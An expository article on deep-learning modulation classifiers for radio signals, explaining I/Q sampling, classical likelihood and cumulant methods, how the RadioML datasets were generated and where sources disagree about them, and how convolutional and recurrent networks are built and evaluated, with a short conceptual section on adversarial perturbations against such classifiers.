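# Deep modulation classifiers and the RadioML datasets as targets of adversarial attack

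## What a modulation classifier does

A modulation classifier identifies how a transmitter encoded its message from a short stretch of the received radio signal. This step comes after detection, which establishes that a signal is present, and before demodulation, which recovers the message. On an ordinary radio link, one end signals the format to the other. An operator monitoring other people's transmissions has to work out the format, usually without knowing the signal's power, exact frequency or timing. Engineers have built classifiers for this situation since the 1980s. Since 2016 most new ones have been neural networks, and researchers have mostly trained, tested and attacked them on RadioML, a family of largely simulated public datasets.

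### Carriers, symbols and constellations

Radio transmission starts from a carrier, a sine wave at one frequency. FM radio, WiFi and GPS use carriers at roughly 100 MHz to 6 GHz. An unvarying carrier conveys no message, so the transmitter modulates it by changing its amplitude, frequency or phase (the point in its cycle that the wave has reached at a given instant). Analogue schemes do this continuously, as when an FM station shifts its frequency with the sound. In digital schemes the transmitter sends a sequence of symbols. Each symbol is one of a fixed set of wave states, lasts for a short fixed time, and carries a fixed number of bits.

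A receiver represents a wave's amplitude and phase with two numbers, I ("in-phase") and Q ("quadrature"). A wave of any amplitude and phase equals the sum of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, I·cos(2πft) + Q·sin(2πft). The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the ratio of Q to I gives the phase. PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software radio, works through the pair I = 0.7, Q = −0.4, which describes a wave of amplitude 0.806 and phase −29.7 degrees. The receiver removes the carrier and records such a pair, called an I/Q sample, at regular intervals. At a sample rate of 2 MHz, it stores two million samples every second. Most of the neural classifiers in this literature take only a list of I/Q samples as input.

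A scheme's constellation is a plot of its permitted symbols, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two points on opposite sides of the origin, at phases of 0 and 180 degrees, and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK (quadrature phase-shift keying) has four points, 90 degrees apart on a circle, and carries two bits. 16QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) varies amplitude as well as phase. Its sixteen points form a four-by-four grid, and each symbol carries four bits. As PySDR's *Digital Modulation* explains, the three schemes occupy the same bandwidth if they send symbols at the same rate with the same pulse shape, so 16QAM can carry four times as much data as BPSK in the same bandwidth. But its points are much closer together, so a little noise can make a receiver mistake one for its neighbour.

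Real transmitters smooth the jumps from one symbol to the next, and receivers take several samples per symbol, so a plot of received I/Q samples shows the constellation points and curved paths between them. The number of samples per symbol also determines how many symbols a classifier's input covers. A window of 128 samples at 8 samples per symbol spans only 16 symbols.

### Noise and other damage to the signal

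Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB). A ratio x is 10·log₁₀(x) dB, so a factor of 10 is 10 dB, a factor of 100 is 20 dB, and a doubling is about 3 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the signal.

If a signal has power 1 and the noise across the whole sampled band has power 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 10, or 10 dB. If the signal fills only an eighth of that band, the SNR measured within the signal's own band is higher. The usual kind of noise spreads evenly over frequency, so only 0.0125 of the noise power lies in the signal's band, and the SNR there is 80, or 19 dB. The 9 dB difference comes only from the choice of band, so an SNR label means little without a stated band. *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and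 Clancy, 2017) uses a third convention, the energy of one symbol divided by the noise power per hertz, which amounts to an SNR over a band as wide as the symbol rate.

Noise comes mostly from heat in the receiver's components and scatters each constellation point into a cloud.

- Frequency offset arises because the oscillators in transmitter and receiver never agree exactly, and because motion shifts the frequency. It makes the whole constellation spin.
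- Sample-rate offset is the same disagreement between the two clocks that time the symbols and the samples. The sampling instants slowly slide along the symbols.
- Multipath fading happens when buildings and vehicles reflect the signal. Copies arrive with different delays and, as PySDR's *Multipath Fading* describes, they reinforce or cancel one another in a pattern that changes as anything moves.

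These effects are large even with decent equipment. The laboratory radios that O'Shea, Roy and Clancy used at 900 MHz held their frequency to within about 2 parts per million, or 1.8 kHz. An offset of that size rotates a constellation by about 83 degrees in 128 microseconds, nearly the 90 degrees between adjacent QPSK points.

### Who needs the answer

Regulators and network operators monitor the spectrum for interference, and the modulation is a clue to what sort of transmitter is causing it. Cognitive radios look for free channels and move into them, which is called dynamic spectrum access. They have to work out who else is present because some users, such as radars, may have a right to protection. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) presents modulation recognition as a way to identify these other users.

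The military use is older. *A Survey of Automatic Modulation Classification Techniques* (Dobre, Abdi and colleagues, 2007), still a standard reference, states that hostile signals "must be located, identified and jammed". Electronic-warfare units need to know a signal's modulation to tell what kind of emitter they have found before they jam or track it, and to read its traffic. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lists jamming, eavesdropping, localisation and the demodulation of an adversary's communications among the military purposes of spectrum sensing. Modulation alone does not identify an individual transmitter. That is a separate task, called specific emitter identification, which relies on small manufacturing differences between radios.

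Many of these users must classify a signal from a fraction of a millisecond of data, because their receivers scan rapidly across many bands or catch brief bursts.

### Likelihood tests and hand-made features

Before neural networks there were two families of method. A likelihood test calculates, for each candidate modulation, how probable the received samples would be if the transmitter had used it, and picks the candidate with the highest figure. In the easiest case the receiver already has the right phase, timing and noise power, and reduces each symbol to one complex number r, with I as its real part and Q as its imaginary part. For a modulation with M constellation points s₁ to s_M, the likelihood of a run of received symbols r₁, r₂ and so on is, up to a factor common to all candidates,

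L = ∏ₖ (1/M) Σₘ exp(−|rₖ − sₘ|² / N₀)

where N₀ is the noise power. A term is large when the received point lies close to a constellation point. The division by M penalises modulations with many points, which would otherwise lie close to everything.

No other classifier makes fewer errors than the likelihood test if the test's assumptions hold, but those assumptions cover a lot, including the carrier phase. Dobre and colleagues simulated the choice between BPSK and QPSK from 100 symbols at an SNR of −3 dB per symbol, and the test was right 97.5% of the time. When they gave the signal a random carrier phase, which any real signal has, and left the test unchanged, its accuracy fell to 63%, where guessing would score 50%. A version that estimates the phase reached 96.8% at −2 dB. But every further unknown adds a search or an integration, and the computation soon becomes impractical. One shortcut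 is to pick the best-fitting symbols instead of averaging over them, but this removes the penalty for extra constellation points. Since both BPSK points also belong to QPSK, QPSK then always fits at least as well.

Feature-based methods reduce the signal to a few statistics that differ between modulations. For example, the QPSK symbols 1, j, −1 and −j (where j is the square root of −1) have squares 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average to zero, while the BPSK symbols 1 and −1 both square to 1. The average square therefore separates BPSK from QPSK, and the average fourth power separates QPSK from 16QAM. Averages of this kind are called higher-order moments, and certain combinations of them are called cumulants. The fourth-order cumulant in the table is the average fourth power minus three times the square of the average square. The values in the table are from Dobre and colleagues, for noise-free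 constellations of unit power.

| | BPSK | QPSK | 16QAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of s² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of s⁴ | 1 | 1 | −0.68 |
| Fourth-order cumulant | −2 | 1 | −0.68 |

Cumulants are attractive because Gaussian noise, the standard model of thermal noise, contributes nothing on average to those above second order. An unknown carrier phase also changes only the angle of the fourth-order cumulant, so a classifier that uses its size can ignore the phase. However, cumulant classifiers need a stronger signal. In the same BPSK-or-QPSK simulation, the cumulant classifier needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 dB to reach 96%, about 6 dB more than the phase-estimating likelihood test. When Dobre and colleagues introduced a timing error of 15% of a symbol, the ratio needed for 96% rose from 4 dB to 6 dB for the cumulant classifier, and from −2 dB to 11 dB for an approximate likelihood test,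 the better method in theory.

Symbols arrive at a fixed rate, so the signal's statistics repeat at that rate. Another group of features uses this property, called cyclostationarity. Brown, in *Cyclostationary Processing*, measures how strongly a BPSK signal's correlation with delayed copies of itself fluctuates at each rate. With 20 samples per symbol, the result spikes at 1/20 of the sample rate and its multiples. These features tolerate timing and phase errors well but need long records. Brown's example uses 100,000 samples, and a cyclic-cumulant classifier in the survey by Dobre and colleagues took 6,000 symbols to tell 16QAM from another sixteen-point constellation 99% of the time at 9 dB. The windows that O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy used in 2016 hold only 8 to 16 symbols.

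### Learning from raw samples

A neural network takes the I/Q samples directly, passes them through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights, and produces a score for each candidate modulation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples, and nobody has to choose the features. On simulated signals, the 2016 network of O'Shea and colleagues matched the accuracy of classifiers built on expert features while working at an SNR 5 to 10 dB lower.

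Their 2017 study tested a stronger version of the older approach, a boosted-tree classifier (a large set of decision trees, each correcting the ones before it). Its input was 28 statistics in place of the 2,048 numbers in each window of 1,024 I/Q samples. On eleven common modulations, the best network was still about 5 dB more sensitive, and at high SNR it reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for the boosted trees.

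Likelihood tests depend on assumptions that an engineer writes down, and the simulations above show what happens when one of them fails. A network's assumptions come from its training examples and are much harder to inspect. In *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning*, Yu, Chen and Kuo (2026) argue that the opacity of deep networks makes failures nearly impossible to diagnose, particularly when a model trained on synthetic data is applied to real signals. Their classifier returns to computed features and decision trees. It has half the parameters of lightweight deep models and needs 3% to 42% of their computation, with higher accuracy across a range of SNRs. Work on the classical statistics also continues. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) draws on likelihood methods for simpler decision statistics that avoid computing the full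 likelihood. Neural networks dominate current research, but receivers in use today do not necessarily contain them.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a weak signal computed to make a classifier err when added to its input. A transmitter might add one to its own output to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper, keeping the perturbation weak enough that the intended recipient can still read the message.

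A simplified classifier shows why an attack can succeed with so little power. Suppose it multiplies each of its 256 input numbers (128 I/Q pairs) by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the signal BPSK if the total is positive and QPSK if it is negative. Random noise raises some products and lowers others, so most of the changes cancel. An attacker who has the weights can shift every product in the same direction, with the largest shifts where the weights are largest. For equal power, this moves the total about 16 times as far as typical noise does (16 is the square root of 256). Noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to move it as far. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave roughly like one for small changes of input. The attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how much the score changes when each input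 number changes slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation for the weights.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier fully, including its structure and weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and has to either send trial signals and observe the classifier's outputs, or train a substitute network and hope that a perturbation that fools it also fools the target. Researchers state the strength of either kind of attack as the ratio of the perturbation's power to that of the signal or the noise.

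Adversarial attacks on RadioML classifiers are easy to test. The dataset is public, and O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy trained their 2016 network in about nine minutes on a single graphics card. Researchers who train a network also have its weights, so they can immediately run a white-box attack and compare the network's accuracy with and without the perturbation. But the receivers that regulators and armed forces operate may run other classifiers on quite different signals, and an attacker may know little about them. It is therefore unclear how much a result on a public dataset shows about attacks on those receivers.

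## How the RadioML datasets were made and what they contain

Unlike researchers in computer vision and speech recognition, radio researchers had no shared datasets on which to compare their ideas. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, set out to supply some, and published both the data and the program that made them. The program runs in GNU Radio, a free toolkit in which users connect ready-made signal-processing blocks into a chain. Software computed all the signals in the 2016 releases, including the noise and fading, without any radio transmission.

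### From text and speech to a waveform

The chain starts with a message, which for the digital modulations is the works of Shakespeare as plain text. Analogue modulations need a continuous signal, so O'Shea and West used the first episode of the podcast *Serial*, which is mostly speech with some interludes and pauses. English text produces an uneven mix of zeros and ones (in ASCII, the standard text code, the first bit of every byte is zero), so the chain scrambles the bits until all symbols are about equally likely.

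Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2022) suggest in their survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* that recurrent networks, which process a signal in time order, do well on RadioML partly because the source text and speech contain patterns over time. If the scrambling works as O'Shea and West describe, this explanation can apply only to the analogue classes.

The next step is modulation. For schemes that use constellation points, one block maps groups of bits to points, and a standard root-raised-cosine filter turns the sequence of points into a smooth waveform with several samples per symbol. The filter's roll-off, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much bandwidth the signal needs beyond the symbol rate. The 2016 code uses 0.35, so the signal fills 1.35 times the symbol rate. At 8 samples per symbol, that is about 17% of the sampled band, and the rest contains only noise. GNU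 Radio's standard blocks produce the other schemes, which are GFSK and CPFSK (both encode bits as frequency shifts), wideband FM, and AM with one or two sidebands.

O'Shea and West wanted the signals to have similar symbol rates and bandwidths. Otherwise a classifier could tell many of them apart by bandwidth alone, without learning anything about the modulation.

### The simulated channel

The waveform then passes through a single GNU Radio block that imitates a radio link. It applies four effects in turn.

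The first is sample-rate offset. The block reads the waveform in steps of 1 + ε samples, where ε is close to zero, and interpolates the values between samples. If ε is 0.0001, the sampling instants shift by one sample every 10,000 samples. The offset ε drifts as a random walk, in which the block adds a small random number at each step and keeps the total within a fixed limit.

The second effect, frequency offset, follows the same recipe. The offset f at sample n is

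f[n] = f[n−1] + w[n], kept between −f_max and +f_max

where w is Gaussian noise. In the 2016 code, w has a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz and f_max is 500 Hz. Both offsets therefore change gradually along the signal, as they would if two oscillators drifted apart.

The third is multipath fading. The block adds together delayed copies of the signal and varies the strength of each by summing sine waves with random phases. According to the block's documentation, GNU Radio's *Dynamic Channel Model*, the user sets the number of sine waves, the maximum Doppler frequency (which determines how fast the fading changes), and the delay and size of each copy. The user also chooses whether there is a direct path between transmitter and receiver and, if so, the ratio of its power to that of the scattered signal. The 2016 code uses a direct path with four times the scattered power, eight sine waves, three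 delayed copies and a maximum Doppler frequency of 1 Hz, which corresponds to very slow movement.

Last, the block adds Gaussian noise, which is set by its standard deviation in each sample. The SNR label is therefore meant to compare the signal with noise over the whole sampled band, not only over the 17% that the signal occupies. Researchers have since found coding errors in several of these steps, including the noise setting.

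### Cutting, scaling and storing

The generator runs this chain to produce a long stream of samples for one modulation at one noise level. It cuts windows of 128 samples from the stream at random positions, so a window can begin anywhere within a symbol. It repeats this with new streams until it has enough windows. At the code's nominal sample rate of 200 kHz, a window lasts 0.64 milliseconds.

O'Shea and West specify that each window should then be scaled to unit energy, meaning that the squares of its 256 numbers add up to 1, to remove features that existed only because of the simulation, such as the overall signal level. The scaling applies to signal and noise together. If the ratio of signal power to noise power is x, the signal accounts for x/(1 + x) of a window's energy, which is 91% at 10 dB, 50% at 0 dB and 1% at −20 dB. An attacker who sets a perturbation's strength as a fraction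 of the window's energy is therefore measuring it almost entirely against noise in the low-SNR windows.

Each window becomes an array of two rows and 128 columns, with the I values in one row and the Q values in the other. This layout avoided complex numbers, which neural-network software of the time handled poorly. It also let researchers borrow networks from image recognition, which can treat a window as a picture two pixels high and 128 wide.

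### Four releases

"RadioML" refers to four files that differ considerably. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux (2020), in *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments*, and Zhang and colleagues agree on the contents shown here. The last column gives the size of the raw numbers at four bytes each.

| Release | Modulations | Samples per window | Labelled SNR, in steps of 2 dB | Windows per modulation and SNR | Total windows | Raw size |
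|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016.04C | 11 | 128 | −20 to 18 dB | about 737 on average | 162,060 | 0.17 GB |
| 2016.10a | 11 | 128 | −20 to 18 dB | 1,000 | 220,000 | 0.23 GB |
| 2016.10b | 10 | 128 | −20 to 18 dB | 6,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 GB |
| 2018.01A | 24 | 1,024 | −20 to 30 dB | 4,096 | 2,555,904 | 21 GB |

RadioML 2016.10a has 1,000 windows for each combination of 11 modulations and 20 SNR levels, or 220,000 in total. RadioML 2018.01A has 4,096 windows for each combination of 24 modulations and 26 SNR levels, or 2,555,904 in total. The total for 2016.04C is not divisible by its 220 combinations, so some combinations must have more windows than others.

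The first release was 2016.04C, which O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy used for their 2016 network. DeepSig distributes the datasets, and O'Shea, Roy and Clancy belonged to the company. It describes 2016.10a as a cleaner and better normalised version that supersedes 2016.04C. Both releases contain the same eleven modulations. The eight digital ones are BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK (eight phases), 16QAM, 64QAM, PAM4 (four amplitude levels), GFSK and CPFSK. The three analogue ones are wideband FM, double-sideband AM and single-sideband AM.

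Sources disagree on whether 2016.10b includes single-sideband AM. An older DeepSig download page describes the file as the larger version "including AM-SSB". Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux list ten modulations without it, as do Zhang and colleagues, and *HFEMCNet* (2026), a paper on a compact classifier, lists eight digital classes and two analogue ones. Ten is more likely, because the file's 1,200,000 windows divide evenly among ten modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, but not among eleven. DeepSig probably meant "excluding".

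The sources also disagree about the number of samples per symbol, which matters more. O'Shea and West wrote only that they used one value for all the digital modulations. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) gives 4 samples per symbol for 2016.10a, which would mean 32 symbols per window. The published generation code sets 8, which gives 16 symbols. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy also wrote that their 2016 windows held 8 to 16 symbols, so 8 samples per symbol is better supported.

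The difference affects how hard the task is. Sixteen symbols can cover at most a quarter of the points of 64QAM. Even for 16QAM, sixteen random symbols cover only about ten of the sixteen points on average, while 32 symbols would cover about fourteen. Much of the confusion between these two classes could therefore come from the short window, whatever network is used. A window of 1,024 samples at 8 samples per symbol would hold 128 symbols, which would reduce the problem, though 256QAM has twice that many points.

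### The 2018 data and the laboratory recordings

The 2018.01A release grew out of a 2017 study in which O'Shea and colleagues compared neural networks with boosted trees. They widened the list to 24 modulations, 19 digital and 5 analogue, including PSK with up to 32 phases, QAM with up to 256 points, and APSK, which places its points on concentric rings. Satellite links use some of these dense constellations, normally with strong signals and little fading. O'Shea and colleagues deliberately applied worse conditions and did not expect any classifier to come near 100% accuracy on the full set. They also defined an easier set of 11 modulations, which differs from the 11 in the 2016 releases. For example, it includes on-off keying but not 64QAM.

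The simulation changed as well. In 2016 many windows came from the same stream and shared its slowly drifting channel. In the 2017 study, each window gets its own random draw of six quantities:

- the roll-off of the pulse-shaping filter, between 0.1 and 0.4
- the timing offset
- the carrier phase, anywhere in the full circle
- the sample-rate offset
- the frequency offset
- the delays of the echoes

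A single parameter, σclk, sets the typical size of both the sample-rate offset and the frequency offset. O'Shea and colleagues used 0.0001 for a minor offset and 0.01 for a moderate one. They gave no unit, but if these values are fractions of the sample rate, the smaller one rotates the constellation by about 37 degrees over a 1,024-sample window and the larger one by ten full turns. They simulated seven versions of the data: noise alone, each of the two offset settings, and four strengths of multipath fading.

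The definition of SNR also changed between releases. The 2016 labels are based on noise over the whole sampled band, and the 2017 labels on noise over a band only as wide as the symbol rate. At 8 samples per symbol, a signal at 0 dB by the 2016 definition is at 9 dB by the 2017 one. Even without coding errors, a network's accuracy "at 0 dB" would therefore describe different conditions in the two releases.

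As well as simulating signals, O'Shea and colleagues recorded real transmissions indoors in the 900 MHz band. They transmitted with one USRP B210, a general-purpose radio that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer, and received with another. They added no artificial impairments to the transmitted signals. To avoid an artefact that this type of receiver creates at the centre of its band, they tuned about 1 MHz away from the signal, then stored the received signals unmodified with their labels. The recordings contain 1.44 million windows across the 24 modulations, all at an SNR of roughly 10 dB.

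The recording conditions were mild. O'Shea and colleagues note that the two radios were practically next to each other, so the direct path was much stronger than any reflections from the room. The paper is inconsistent about how stable the radios' oscillators were. One passage describes separate free-running oscillators and gives a figure of 2 parts per million, enough to turn a constellation by 83 degrees in 128 microseconds. Another describes GPS-disciplined modules stable to about 75 parts per billion, or 68 Hz at 900 MHz, which would turn the constellation by only 3 degrees in the same time. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the recordings would need to know which applied.

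### Which data the public 2018 file holds

The evidence points to 2018.01A being purely simulated, although DeepSig's older page describes it as including "both synthetic simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings". If it is purely simulated, a good result on it is not a result on real radio signals.

The name of the download, "2018.01.OSC.0001_1024x2M", is a clue to its contents. "1024x2M" matches about two million windows of 1,024 samples each. "OSC.0001" very probably means an oscillator setting of 0.0001, the smaller of the two σclk values. O'Shea and colleagues used the simulated data with that setting for their largest training runs, with up to two million windows.

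The file's contents are stronger evidence that it is simulated. It has exactly 4,096 windows for every modulation at each of 26 SNR levels from −20 to 30 dB, the range of the simulations in the 2017 study. The smaller simulated sets in that study have the same structure, with 239,616 windows each (24 modulations × 26 SNR levels × 384 windows). All 1.44 million recordings were made at about 10 dB, but the public file has only 98,304 windows at that level, enough for less than 7% of them. DeepSig could have included a few of these recordings, or made others at different signal strengths, but its page gives neither the number of recordings in the file nor a way to identify them. Most likely, the page describes the data for the whole study, and the download contains only one simulated part of it.

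Other papers repeat the confusion about how 2018.01A was made. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux wrote that it holds signals sent through a real indoor environment, and Zhang and colleagues wrote that it came from a real laboratory. *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022), a thesis, calls it a "real dataset" but also describes how GNU Radio blocks simulated its impairments. *G-AMC* (2026) combines the two halves of the 2017 study, attributing the signals to both a USRP B210 and a simulated fading channel. *HFEMCNet* also says the signals were recorded over the air. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) describes both 2016.10a and 2018.01A as simulations, which fits the evidence better. Robustness results on 2018.01A should not count as tests on real signals unless the researchers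 made their own recordings.

### Why RadioML became the default

Before RadioML, most researchers trained on data they generated themselves and did not share. That has only partly changed. Of the 46 neural classifiers in the main table of the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 24 used RadioML, 20 used only private data and two used other public datasets. Private datasets are common among the networks that take images or hand-designed statistics as input. All eleven networks that combine different kinds of layer used RadioML.

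RadioML 2016.10a became popular partly because O'Shea and West made it easy to use. They put a working example classifier online with the data and asked researchers to use the ready-made file instead of generating their own, so that results would be comparable. DeepSig later offered the files for free under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. Once a few papers had reported results on 2016.10a, anyone with a new network had a reason to use it too. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) cites the dataset's public availability and use in the literature as its reasons for choosing it. Its experiments drop the three analogue classes, which leaves 160,000 windows.

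2016.10a also stayed more popular than its larger successors because of its size. Zhang and colleagues trained fourteen networks on each release with the same graphics card. MCLDNN, one of the most accurate, took 17 seconds for each pass through the 2016.10a training data and finished after 103 passes, or about half an hour. On 2018.01A it took 662 seconds for each of 92 passes, or about 17 hours. A researcher can try twenty variants of a network on 2016.10a, or attack each of them at ten power levels, in about a day.

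The 2016 and 2018 releases are still the usual benchmarks in 2026, although DeepSig now offers them only for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers build new datasets from real signals. *HFEMCNet*, from September 2026, tests on 2016.10a, 2016.10b and 2018.01A. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, from July, uses 2016.10a and half of 2018.01A, because the hardware could not handle the full file. *G-AMC*, from April, uses only 2018.01A. Papers that use newer data tend to keep the older datasets too. For example, *RadioLLM* (2025), which adapts a large language model to radio signals, uses three of the four releases along with RML22, a dataset of 420,000 windows that other researchers built as a corrected replacement for 2016.10a.

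Researchers use the same RadioML files but test on them differently. Zhang and colleagues trained on 60% of the windows and tested on 20%, Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux split theirs in half, and *HFEMCNet* trains on 72,000 of the 220,000 windows in 2016.10a. Researchers also choose different SNR ranges, which has a large effect on average accuracy because no classifier performs well at −20 dB. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux kept the part of 2018.01A from 0 to 30 dB, and *G-AMC* keeps the part from −10 to 20 dB. Both selections contain 16 SNR levels and 1,572,864 windows, but the second includes five levels below 0 dB.

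## Convolutional, recurrent and transformer classifiers

Every network in this section takes one window and outputs a score for each modulation. A final softmax step converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest gives the label. The networks differ in how they compute the scores. Convolutional networks run short pattern detectors along the window. Recurrent networks process the samples in time order and keep a running summary. Transformers cut the window into pieces and compare each piece with the others. A network's size is its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

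### The 2016 convolutional network

A convolutional filter is a short list of weights that slides along the signal. A filter three samples long, with weights a, b and c and an offset d, computes at each position n of the I row

y[n] = max(0, a·I[n−1] + b·I[n] + c·I[n+1] + d)

The max(0, ·) sets negative results to zero. Without such a step, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. If the weights are −1, 0 and 1 and d is zero, the output is positive wherever I is rising and zero wherever it is falling. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so delaying the signal by three samples just delays the output by the same amount. This suits RadioML, whose windows can begin at any point within a symbol.

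Radio engineers already used a similar operation in the matched filter, which slides a copy of the expected pulse along the received signal and averages out much of the noise. Its output peaks where the two line up. In 2016 O'Shea and colleagues expected a convolutional network to learn many such filters without the timing and carrier recovery that a matched-filter receiver needs first.

Their network has four layers. The first slides 64 filters, each one row high and three samples long, along I and Q separately. The second has 16 filters that span both rows and so combine I with Q. The last two layers are dense, and the final one produces the 11 scores. After training, the first-layer filters looked like simple edge and slope detectors. The two convolutional layers have only 256 and 6,160 parameters. Most of the weights are in the first dense layer, because each of its units has a weight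 for every one of the nearly 2,000 numbers the convolutions output.

Researchers usually test a wider version of this design, known as VT-CNN2, with 256 and 80 filters. Published parameter counts for "the 2016 network" vary widely because people rebuilt it with different filter lengths and numbers of filters. In *Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Distributed Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors*, Rajendran, Meert and colleagues (2017) used filters eight samples long and counted 5,451,096 weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a version with 1,592,383. For the longer windows of 2018.01A, the same design grows to 13,064,524 because the dense layer receives eight times as many inputs.

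O'Shea and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 64.4% over all signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). They trained on about 96,000 windows and kept about 64,000 for validation and testing. Their windows overlapped by half, so a random split could put some of the same samples in both the training and held-out sets and raise the score. A rebuilt version of their classifier averages only 56% on 2016.10a, calculated from the accuracies that *HFEMCNet* lists for each SNR.

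### Deeper networks and skip connections

For windows of 1,024 samples, O'Shea and colleagues designed two deeper networks in their 2017 study. One follows VGG, a style from image recognition that stacks many layers of small filters. I and Q enter as two channels, so every filter covers both from the start. After each convolution, a pooling step keeps the larger of every two neighbouring outputs and so halves the length. The data changes shape as follows:

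- The input has 2 channels of 1,024 samples.
- The first convolution has 64 filters and puts out 64 channels of 1,024 values, which pooling cuts to 512.
- Six more rounds of convolution and pooling leave 64 channels of 8 values, or 512 numbers.
- Two dense layers of 128 units and a softmax layer turn these into 24 scores.

Pooling also lets each filter cover more of the input. If the filters are three samples long, each of the eight final positions depends on 382 input samples, or about 48 symbols at 8 samples per symbol. The 2016 network has no pooling, and its second layer covers only five samples, less than one symbol, so only its dense layers can combine information across symbols.

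The other design is a residual network, or ResNet. Adding layers to an ordinary network eventually makes it harder to train, because the gradient that guides the weights has to pass back through every layer and can shrink on the way. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output:

y = x + F(x)

F stands for the convolutions that the connection bypasses. The derivative of y is 1 + F′(x), so part of the gradient always passes back unchanged. If extra layers don't help, training can leave F near zero. O'Shea and colleagues grouped these units into six stacks of 32 filters, each ending with a pooling step that halves the length, and used the same dense layers as the VGG design.

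They reported 257,099 parameters for the VGG network and 236,344 for the ResNet, but the ResNet figure does not match the layer table printed with it. Harper, Thornton and Larson (2023), in *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, rebuilt the ResNet and got 165,144 parameters, the count the table gives if the filters are three samples long. The ResNet that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2016.10a is a different network, taken from another study, and has 3,098,283 parameters.

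Adding depth can make a network smaller, because each pooling step shrinks the input to the first dense layer. The shallowest version that O'Shea and colleagues tried had 2.1 million parameters, and the one with six stacks had about 229,000. Accuracy rose steadily with depth and levelled off at around six stacks.

On the easier set of eleven modulations, accuracy peaked at 99.8% for the ResNet and 98.3% for the VGG network. On all 24 modulations with noise alone, the ResNet matched the other classifiers' accuracy at SNRs 2 to 6 dB lower. The amount of training data mattered more than the choice between the two networks. High-SNR accuracy was close to chance with fewer than about 4,000 to 8,000 training windows, then rose by 5 to 20 percentage points with each doubling, reaching roughly 95% at about a million windows. With 240,000 windows, it ranged from about 80% in the best of the simulated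 channels to 59% in the worst. The public 2018.01A file probably comes from one of the milder channels.

Harper and colleagues later improved on the ResNet by changing the convolutional design. They used longer filters in the early layers and dilated some filters, which means spacing out their weights. A three-weight filter that skips every other sample spans five samples without extra computation. Instead of the usual flattening, they took the mean and variance of each filter's output over time, so the dense layers receive the same number of inputs for a window of any length.

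They trained on a million windows of 2018.01A and tested on 1.5 million. The rebuilt ResNet averaged 59.2% accuracy over all SNRs and peaked at 93.7%. Their best network, with 202,880 parameters, averaged 63.7% and peaked at 98.9%. It reached 91% at 6 dB, while the original ResNet needed about 10 dB for similar accuracy.

### Recurrent networks and the choice of input

A recurrent network reads the window one sample at a time. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), carries two lists of numbers from step to step: a memory c and an output h. At each step it takes the new sample x and the previous h, and computes three gates, each a list of values between 0 and 1. The input gate i sets how much new information enters the memory, the forget gate f how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate o how much of the memory shows in the output:

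c_new = f·c + i·tanh(W·[x, h] + b)

h_new = o·tanh(c_new)

Each gate has its own weights and offsets, like W and b. If f stays near 1, the memory can hold information for many steps, so the network can in principle relate symbols at opposite ends of the window.

The LSTM of Rajendran and colleagues has two layers of 128 cells. The second layer reads the outputs of the first and passes only its output at the last sample to the softmax layer. A layer of 128 cells with m inputs has 4 × (128 × (128 + m) + 128) parameters, since each of the three gates and the new-information term has its own weights and biases. The first layer has two inputs and 67,072 parameters, the second has 128 inputs and 131,584 parameters, and the softmax layer has 1,419 parameters, for a total of 200,075. Every time step uses the same weights, whatever the length of the window.

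Rajendran and colleagues converted each I/Q sample to amplitude and phase before feeding it to the network. They scaled the amplitudes over the window and the phase to between −1 and 1. When they fed the same network raw I and Q, its accuracy stayed at 9%, about what guessing among eleven classes would give.

A small calculation shows why the conversion might help. An unknown carrier phase θ turns each sample into

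I′ = I·cos θ − Q·sin θ, Q′ = I·sin θ + Q·cos θ

so both numbers change, by amounts that depend on each other. In amplitude and phase, the amplitude stays the same and the phase shifts by θ. A frequency offset adds a steady slope to the phase and also leaves the amplitude alone. Yu and colleagues use polar coordinates in their tree-based classifier for the same reason. The conversion also spares the network a calculation that weighted sums do badly, since amplitude involves squares and phase involves a ratio.

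Recurrent networks can work well without polar inputs. A GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with two layers and 151,179 parameters, trained on raw I and Q, scores 83% to 88% on 2016.10a at 0 dB and above in the runs that *HFEMCNet* lists. This is a few points behind the LSTM. The 9% result was probably a failure of training. Rajendran and colleagues found no gain from giving polar inputs to their convolutional network.

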